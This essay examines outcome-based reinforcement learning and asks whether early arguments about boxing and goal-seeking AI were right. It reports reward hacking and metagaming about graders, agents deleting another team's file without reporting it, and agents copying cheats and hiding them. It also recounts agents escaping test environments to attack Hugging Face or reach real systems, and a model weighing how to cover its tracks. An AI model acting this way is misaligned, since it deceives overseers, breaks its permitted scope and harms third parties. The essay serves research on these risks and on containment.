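Unlike pretraining, outcome-based reinforcement learning has no fixed document for the model to predict. The model writes an attempt, reads back each token as it goes, and gets a score at the end. In a simplified form of the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, training adjusts the network to increase this quantity for each attempt:

A × Σ log P(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1)

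The sum is the same as in pretraining, except that it runs over tokens the model wrote itself. A is the attempt's score minus the average score of all attempts at that question. Training makes every token in the attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Eight start by working through a small case, and six of those reach the right answer. The other eight go straight to the general problem, and two of those reach it. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.5, and A, the score minus the average, is 0.5 for each right attempt and −0.5 for each wrong one. A adds up to +2 across the attempts that start with a small case and −2 across the rest. Training therefore makes the model more likely to start with a small case because doing so led to more right answers, even if people rarely write that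 way.

An agent's tokens are also commands that change files, databases and web pages, and training gives each token credit for the final score. Training therefore rewards getting round a restriction whenever the restriction prevents a passing score and the grader doesn't detect the breach. MONA would stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions.

This doesn't establish that the trained model values high scores, since different goals could produce the same behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a toy game that rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent kept collecting keys it had no boxes for, because it had learned to pursue keys, which usually went along with the reward.

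### An early forecast

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that language models gave less myopic answers to written questions after training on human feedback. This was weak evidence, since what a model says it would choose may not match what it does. Ngo and colleagues made a more testable prediction. They expected that a model that understood how people check its work could behave as intended most of the time and cheat only where it expected nobody to notice. They called this behavior situationally-aware reward hacking.

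They also warned that punishing cheats rewards subtler ones. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, an unnoticed cheat earns 1, and one that reviewers catch earns −1. A crude cheat caught 90% of the time then averages −0.8, while a subtle one caught 10% of the time averages +0.8. Training therefore eliminates the crude cheat and reinforces the subtle one. Reviewers then catch fewer cheats and may conclude that the model has improved.

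### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported how reasoning of this kind had developed in the model o3. They examined versions saved during reinforcement learning that targeted only capability, before any safety training. The model had never trained on alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. Yet the share of these tests in which it wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about grading and oversight, also increased in hard engineering tasks.

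Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. In another test, the researchers told the model either that a high score would block its release or that a low score would. As training went on, the model mentioned evaluation more often only in the first case, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

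The model's behaviour changed less than its reasoning. In a test where it could lie to a safety board about its earlier answers, the rate of bad behaviour was high throughout and ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments. Later safety training cut metagaming in the log test from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, but on an impossible coding task metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model in the log test had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing its metagaming down.

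Safety training may not keep models from reasoning about reward. A commenter on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes the researchers as saying that such reasoning also increased when they gave safety-trained models more capability training, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

A model can write a great deal about its grader without letting this affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the effect directly. They took a saved version of o3 and trained two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured:

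grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

If the copies used the style in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed its developers instead of the grader would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero.

The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3. It stayed small when the invented documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the developer. Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about honesty for a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. The model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or task completion strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but had much less effect on the early version.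 To check the method, the researchers applied it to an open model that others had trained to cheat. That model's average gap was 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is the best evidence so far that training on outcomes makes something like the first premise of the circumvention argument true, but it comes mainly from a single training run before any safety training. It also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks approval to protect some other goal.

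### How often agents cheat

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan gives 20 finished models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scorer. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

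| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be noise. Højmark and colleagues say that every leading laboratory is scaling up reinforcement learning, so its use alone can't explain why one model cheats almost 80 times as often as another. Rates also differ a lot between models from the same company, such as Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

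Details of the training probably explain much of the spread. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version.

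A low rate on one set of tests doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere, and some models may cheat less because they recognise a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests of an earlier version of the model at the top of Gray Swan's table. In simulated cybersecurity tasks with its usual safeguards off, this version took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, although it had never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own test.

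In July, AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It did not prompt any of the models to cheat. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitoring model could miss cases.

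Agents also pick up cheating from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

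### Out of the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. This is very close to the case the pessimists described, in which agents confined to a box could score higher by leaving it and were able to find a way out.

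Anthropic's incidents that month began when a third-party tester mistakenly left an environment connected to the internet. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases. Anthropic says the tester had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. After a preliminary investigation, the company attributed the models' behavior to motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away signs that its targets are real, and to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate.

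Some later cases came from everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and working around limits on the data and pages it could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these actions much less severe than the summer's incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

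### A stake in the task or in the world?

In nearly all these cases, something was stopping the agent from finishing its task. The agent had less at stake than the chess robot, but the circumvention argument may still apply. It requires only that the agent have enough at stake to make getting around the restriction worthwhile, and finishing the current task can be enough.

Suppose an agent cares only about passing one test, and would pass with probability q if it worked honestly and probability p if it cheated. If a failed cheat has no consequence beyond failing the test, cheating is the better choice whenever p is greater than q. The oracle that expected to answer 90% of its questions correctly would gamble only at very good odds. But when a task has no honest solution, q is zero, and even a cheat with a 1% chance of working is worth trying. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm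 that every task is solvable, because agents often look for workarounds when they can't finish a task.

An agent whose goal ends with its task has no reason to wait months for an opportunity or to resist being shut down after it finishes. Those behaviours, which the pessimists feared most, require a goal that extends beyond the task. But limiting an agent's goal to its task protects people less as tasks get longer. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption would be useful to an agent throughout a month-long project.

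Ngo and colleagues suggest that a model with a more general goal should represent outcomes it could influence, predict which actions lead to them, and consistently choose actions it expects to bring about the ones it favours. The evidence is weakest for consistency. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A utility maximizer with the goal of getting its work accepted would be unlikely to repeat a move it had just seen fail, so this looks more like imitation, or a bad habit, than the pursuit of a goal. But the habit can persist. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no examples to copy, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't.

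*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from tests and elsewhere, lists 25 in which an agent both overstepped its bounds and deceived someone. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No incident involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the logs, which an agent with a lasting goal to protect would have reason to do. Lack of ability could also explain why none did. The catalogue concludes that keeping a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities these agents have shown.

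Some behaviour is harder to explain by the task a model was given. Anthropic has collected cases in which models went against a user's instructions because of a motive of their own, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. This behaviour is closer to having a stake in what happens in the world. But the cases don't show that training on outcomes produced the motive, since a model could also have learned it by imitating people during pretraining.

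Researchers have also tested whether models that learn to cheat in training go on to misbehave more widely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes an Anthropic experiment in which they did so strongly and consistently, sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Preventing the cheating stopped this, as did varied safety training and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable there. When Sid Black and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with four open models, the models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some runs.

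### Why companies choose agents

A developer could avoid most of these problems by selling a predictor that only answers questions. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason to expect that agents would outcompete it anyway. A person has to read a tool's suggestion and carry it out, so an agent has the advantage wherever speed or scale matters. An agent can also learn to choose what to calculate next, which data to look at and which programs to run. These choices make it more capable, even at answering questions.

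R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics without human demonstrations, which supports the technical part of this argument. So even a company that wants only an oracle has a motive to train it on outcomes, but that training removes the consequence-blindness that made a pretrained predictor attractive.

The output channel has widened for similar reasons. In the box games, Yudkowsky had to persuade a reluctant gatekeeper to open the box. Companies have since chosen to give AI systems more access, because an assistant that can read a customer's email and browse the web is worth more than one that can't. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that this creates far too many interactions for people to monitor effectively, and argue that a company that kept its AI tightly confined would lose out to a more reckless one.

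They are right about products, but boxes are still used more than they suggest. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation. It also installed a classifier to detect escape attempts. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Earlier in the year, the company had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Containment has become ordinary engineering in testing and training, where internet access brings in no revenue, but customers pay for agents that can reach their files and accounts.

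Competition also affects training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, so it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and returned them to use only after repairs. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and models kept training in flawed environments longer than they should have.

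## Was the earlier framing wrong, or right about a different kind of system?

By the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, many people who worked on AI safety had grown tired of the old argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from that month, describes how the argument's best-known illustration, the paperclip maximizer, had fallen out of favour. This imagined AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into them. Critics objected that language models don't have goals, and that a system that only predicts the next token will behave well if told to imitate someone nice.

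Whether the early writers were right depends on which of their claims one means. People credit them with four:

1. A system that has a stake, knows about its restriction, can get round it and has a rich enough channel will get round it.
2. Any sufficiently capable AI will meet those conditions.
3. Such systems will arrive before people have had much practice with safer ones.
4. Restricted designs therefore deserve little work.

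Critics have rarely challenged the claim that a system meeting all the conditions will get round its restriction. The claim is close to true by definition, as long as the chance of success is high enough to justify the risk of getting caught. But readers can't learn from it which machines will meet the conditions, when people will build them or what researchers should do in the meantime.

### Does a capable system need goals?

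Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to become utility maximizers because other agents could exploit them if they didn't. Writers on AI safety call this a coherence argument. In 2018 Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, pointed out that the argument doesn't show that a capable system has any particular goal.

Shah's proof is very short. Take any system, write h for everything that has happened so far and a for its next action, and define:

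U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the system does, it maximizes the sum of U. A robot that only twitches scores 5 over five steps, and it would have scored 4 if it had done something else once. If it then breaks down, breaking down also scores highest under U. The robot is an expected-utility maximizer, yet it has no reason to guard its off-switch. Omohundro's traveller is also coherent if they like driving in circles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also argues that a utility function can always rate an agent's actual history above every other, so coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

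The theorem people usually cite here, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives a compact way to describe consistent choices. Someone with a consistent ranking of ten outcomes can describe their choices between all 45 pairs with one ordered list. The theorem extends this to gambles by giving each outcome a number, but it doesn't restrict which outcomes get high numbers. Shah added that in a world without chance, the theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking, and it would be strange if that were enough to show that an AI will kill people.

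Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence arguments still create a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One commenter suggested that the connection was simplicity, because a machine with an arbitrary response to every possible history would need a lookup table larger than the universe, so the machines people can build will have more orderly preferences. Shah agreed with the broader point, though a robot that only twitches is easy to build and isn't goal-directed.

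Alex Turner proved that if rewards are assigned at random to the possible final states of a small world, then for most assignments the best policy for a sufficiently far-sighted agent is to steer towards parts of the future that leave more of those states within reach. This is a good mathematical version of Omohundro's idea that resources help with almost any goal. But it concerns optimal agents, and developers don't choose rewards at random. It also requires far-sightedness, which the designers of myopic agents wanted to remove.

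The dispute resumed in 2026, when a commenter under Shah's post objected that his construction ignores how the argument works in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning environment grades later outcomes, the commenter argued, so training eliminates strategies that run in circles, whatever odd preference might have justified them. Another commenter replied that this supplies the step Shah had said was missing. To conclude that a very competent agent will be dangerous, the argument needs a reason beyond the agent's intelligence to think that outcomes matter to it, and training on outcomes is one such reason.

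That reply seems right, and it makes the pessimists' claim depend on how developers train a system. Reinforcement learning on finished tasks grades outcomes, unlike pretraining on finished documents. Shah later wrote that he expected goal-directed systems more than before, because reinforcement learning seemed more likely to lead to advanced AI than he had once thought.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more technical objection. Anyone who represents an agent as a utility maximizer has to assume that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many preferences aren't like that. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to choose if the egg came with an extra dollar. If they had been indifferent at first, the extra dollar would have made them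 prefer the egg.

Such a person could lose money by swapping the egg for the album, then swapping the album for the egg minus a dollar. But they can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down, so once they have given up the egg, they keep the album. Thornley argued that an agent that can foresee the offers it will get can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences. It therefore doesn't need to fill in the gaps in its preferences and become a utility maximizer.

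One critic observed that after enough choices, an agent with this policy would look as if its preferences were complete. Another asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley proposes an agent that people can switch off. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, tried and failed to find a formula for one. Thornley thinks it failed because it considered only complete preferences, which it believed coherence arguments required. An agent whose preferences are incomplete in the right way might have no preference about its off-switch. If this works, the pessimists gave up on a restricted design partly because they wrongly believed that a theorem required complete preferences.

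### Tools first, then agents

Yudkowsky expected AI to go from weak to overwhelming so quickly that people would get little practice with weak systems. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's recent introduction to its views, still uses the game of Go to show how this can happen. Within about a year, programs went from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best.

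Language models took longer to become agents. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but agents that could carry out hours of programming became common only in 2025. For about five years, people had systems that were fairly general but not very agentic, so the early writers were wrong about the order of events.

Karnofsky did better when he wrote in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture" of how advanced AI would work. In 2023 a LessWrong user asked how this prediction had turned out and credited him with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI. But the user thought Gwern's opposing prediction would prove right in the end, because developers were already turning their models into agents as fast as they could.

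A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought both camps had been "fairly wrong", because single models were useful for many more things than supporters of tool AI had predicted but were also extremely non-agentic. This surprised the commenter, who would have expected so much general ability to require agency. Another commenter disagreed, but would admit to having been very wrong if, in five years, nobody had deliberately held agents back and the best systems were still basically autocomplete, couldn't take a long series of actions without human help and couldn't learn as they went.

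Three years later, agents take hundreds of actions in a row, so most of that test has already come out in the pessimists' favor. The description of models as non-agentic was out of date within about two years. The remark about generality has held up better, and it is a bigger problem for the old framing, because if general ability required goals about the world, nobody should have been able to build GPT-3 without them.

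The same discussion returned to a story that Nate Soares had used to explain why giving an AI a goal is hard. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The broom maximizes its expected score, so pouring another bucket is worthwhile if there is even a 1% chance that the cauldron isn't full. It also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off.

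A commenter argued in 2023 that a robot run by a language model would fill the cauldron, use common sense, and stop if asked. If giving an intelligent system an ordinary goal were as hard as the story suggests, GPT-4 should often have taken instructions too literally. It mostly didn't, probably because it had learned from human writing what people mean by such requests. Someone else replied that a model could also learn agency and deception from that writing, and would then be harder to predict than a system with an explicit goal.

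Soares's worry about a system that pushes too hard for success has held up fairly well with the agents of 2026, but his worry about goals that leave things out has held up badly as an account of what models understand. When these agents cheat, it isn't because they misunderstand what people want. Astral Codex Ten recounts a case in which Claude Mythos found the answer key to a test on a badly configured machine. Anthropic was using an experimental method to translate the model's internal activity into words, and the translation showed the model considering how to cover its tracks. It seems to have understood the rules well enough to know that it was breaking them.

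### A temporary reprieve

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted that the old problem would return. As Astral Codex Ten summarizes it, early language models could answer prompts but couldn't carry out complex tasks. Companies wanted models that could, so they would add training on coding, hacking and games, which would give models goals based on success. These goals would include finishing the current task, repeating the kinds of action that had worked before, and gaining abilities useful for tasks in general.

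The blog post calls the attack on Hugging Face a textbook case of the first of these goals. It also lists reasons for caution. The test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and the test environment may have been faulty.

Some writers denied that the agents had gone rogue, because the agents were still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given them. *Going rogue* answers that a paperclip maximizer also pursues the objective it was given, and is dangerous because it does so competently. One sceptic pointed out that the attack ended when Hugging Face's security team intervened, and that the agents hadn't shown any concern for their own existence apart from the task. A chess engine is similar, in that it pursues winning single-mindedly but has no goals outside the game.

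*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which looks back at the year since the book of the same name, describes behaviour that is harder to explain by a single task. It reports that over the summer, groups of agents acquired resources, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality, and some took self-sacrificing actions. The agents might have been pursuing a shared goal, but they learned from human writing and might also have been imitating how people behave in groups.

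The economist Joshua Gans had been optimistic about AI. He had doubted that the paperclip story would come true and had argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing development. After reading an independent analysis of the attack, he concluded in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that there was now such evidence.

But the explanation in *AI 2027* supports only part of the earlier framing. Pretrained models had more general ability than any earlier program, but they didn't behave like this until companies added training that rewards success. If that training caused the change, the attack is evidence for the pessimists' view of outcome-seeking agents, but also some evidence against their view that any sufficiently capable AI would become one.

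### Machines that nobody has built yet

Defenders of the old argument can reply that none of these systems is the kind they meant. Bensinger and colleagues claim that artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior". Today's models surpass people at some things but not at everything, so their good behaviour can't refute that claim.

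"Sufficiently intelligent" was never given a threshold, so if a system stays in its box, a pessimist can always say it wasn't intelligent enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they say contains little of the evidence its title promises. They are not neutral, since they wrote the essay to answer critics who say their company's work will destroy the world.

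A LessWrong commenter gave a fair answer to the charge, using the example of a dog in a fire. People who expect the fire to kill the dog make different testable predictions from anyone who says the fire will go out, but not from someone who agrees that it will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive. Similarly, the pessimists risked being wrong when they predicted general, agentic AI while others expected tools or collections of separate modules. Their predictions do much less to distinguish them from people who also expected powerful agents but don't expect disaster.

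At least one early text did suggest a threshold. A page on "big-picture strategic awareness" in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, suggested that strategies such as self-preservation should arise naturally once an agent that chooses actions for their consequences broadly understands its own situation. One sceptic argues that language models have reached this point and that the prediction has failed. The sceptic describes an experiment in which a model could either finish its task or interfere with a script that would shut it down. When the testers asked it to let the shutdown happen, it did, even after they said they would delete and replace it.

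This is decent evidence against a survival drive in that model. Defenders can say that the threshold applied only to agents that choose actions for their consequences, and that a model which gives way when asked isn't one. But then broad understanding isn't enough to cross the threshold, and the argument depends on whether training produces such agents. One AI developer, whose researchers study models' personas, similarly objects to the assumption that a model will pursue one narrow goal, saying that models are in practice much more psychologically complicated. A critic replied that instrumental convergence is still a fact about the world. Both could be right, since the usefulness of money or survival for most goals doesn't show that a particular model will seek them.

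Another defence is that powerful planning is itself dangerous, and it matters little whether the planner has goals. In the debate over coherence, Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without wanting resources. A reviewer replied that Google Maps works inside a model people gave it. A general planner has to build its own model of the world, and any good model will include the fact that resources are useful.

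The reviewer also thought it made little difference whether a person or the AI carried out the plan. People who can't understand the plan just act for the AI, as Alice would, and people who can understand it might as well check it and let the AI carry it out.

This dilemma is less convincing when people can check a plan one step at a time, or understand its purpose but not its details. The early writers were right to worry about harmful plans, but the circumvention argument doesn't describe a planner that has no stake in the outcome.

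A system might also grab resources without knowing it. One commenter noted that superhuman chess programs had never tried to shut down other programs to free up computing power. Another worked out how a program like AlphaZero could learn to do this. Searching through possible moves uses a lot of memory, and when a computer runs out, the operating system may kill other programs. The chess program could then use the freed memory to search further and play better, so training might reinforce wide searches that use a lot of memory early in the game, without the program ever knowing that other programs existed.

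The first commenter drew a different lesson from this story. No theorem about utility maximizers would have revealed the problem, but a programmer who understood memory management could have prevented it with a fixed limit. Containment works well for faults like this one because nothing is trying to get around the limit.

### What the dismissals cost

Some commentators think pessimism about boxing did practical harm. In LessWrong discussions from about 2023, they complained that people had mostly stopped talking about containment after Yudkowsky's box games. AI companies then connected models to the web and to command lines without much pressure to justify it. One commenter compared a partial restriction to a chess handicap. The program Stockfish could play without its queen and still beat this commenter every time, but it usually couldn't if it also lost both rooks. Another asked whether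 a campaign for boxing might have delayed web-connected chatbots by a year or two, and admitted that nobody can know.

Others remember the debate differently. One replied that people broadly agreed that a box couldn't hold a rapidly improving AI for long, but not that boxing was pointless in the meantime. The 2012 paper on controlling oracles fits this account. It described most controls as discouraging, but it recommended using physical ones in every case and suggested there were grounds for more research on oracles. The claim that restricted designs deserve little work was more common in conversation than in the papers.

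There was also a better argument for that claim than the one most people heard. In one discussion, a participant said that everyone who had done useful work on oracles accepted that the world would end if several organizations had one for a significant time. They studied what a single group could achieve with the only oracle for perhaps six months. On this view, even a perfect box solves little, because somebody else will soon build an AI without one. The participant said researchers avoided saying this in public because it sounded like a request to let them run the universe, and instead told newcomers that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves.

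Before about 2019, the dismissals can't have prevented many useful experiments, because nobody had a capable general system to put in a box. But engineers could still have developed good habits by working out in advance how to isolate test machines, what to log and who may relax a control.

Those habits were still missing in places when the models arrived. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated models on a separate system that it didn't monitor by default. An employee told Booth that models had broken out of their test environments before.

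Commercial pressure probably explains more of this than anything people wrote on a forum. It is hard to imagine a campaign for boxing keeping a profitable assistant offline for long. Such a campaign might have had more effect on internal testing, where the worst failures of July 2026 began.

### What would favour each reading

If the early writers were right about a more capable kind of system, we would expect agents to break rules more often for reasons beyond the current task as models improve, even if developers repair the training tasks that reward cheating. For example, an agent might accept a lower score now to keep access to computers it could use later, or copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown it had been told to allow. If the framing was mistaken about what intelligence produces, we would expect rule-breaking to stay closely connected to what training rewarded, and to fall as developers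 fix those tasks, however capable the models become.

A more informative test would compare two equally capable systems, one trained on outcomes and the other trained only to predict. If the predictor also began to choose answers for their effects on the world, that would support the view that ability itself tends to give a system a stake in what happens. If only the system trained on outcomes did so, the early writers would have been right about systems built that way but wrong to attribute the danger to intelligence. Nobody has yet built a pure predictor that matches the best agents.

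Either test would have to be realistic enough that the models couldn't tell they were being tested, since a system with a lasting goal would have a reason to hide that goal. The pessimists would also have to say in advance how capable a system must be for them to expect it to resist its restrictions. Otherwise they could again dismiss a well-behaved system as not intelligent enough.
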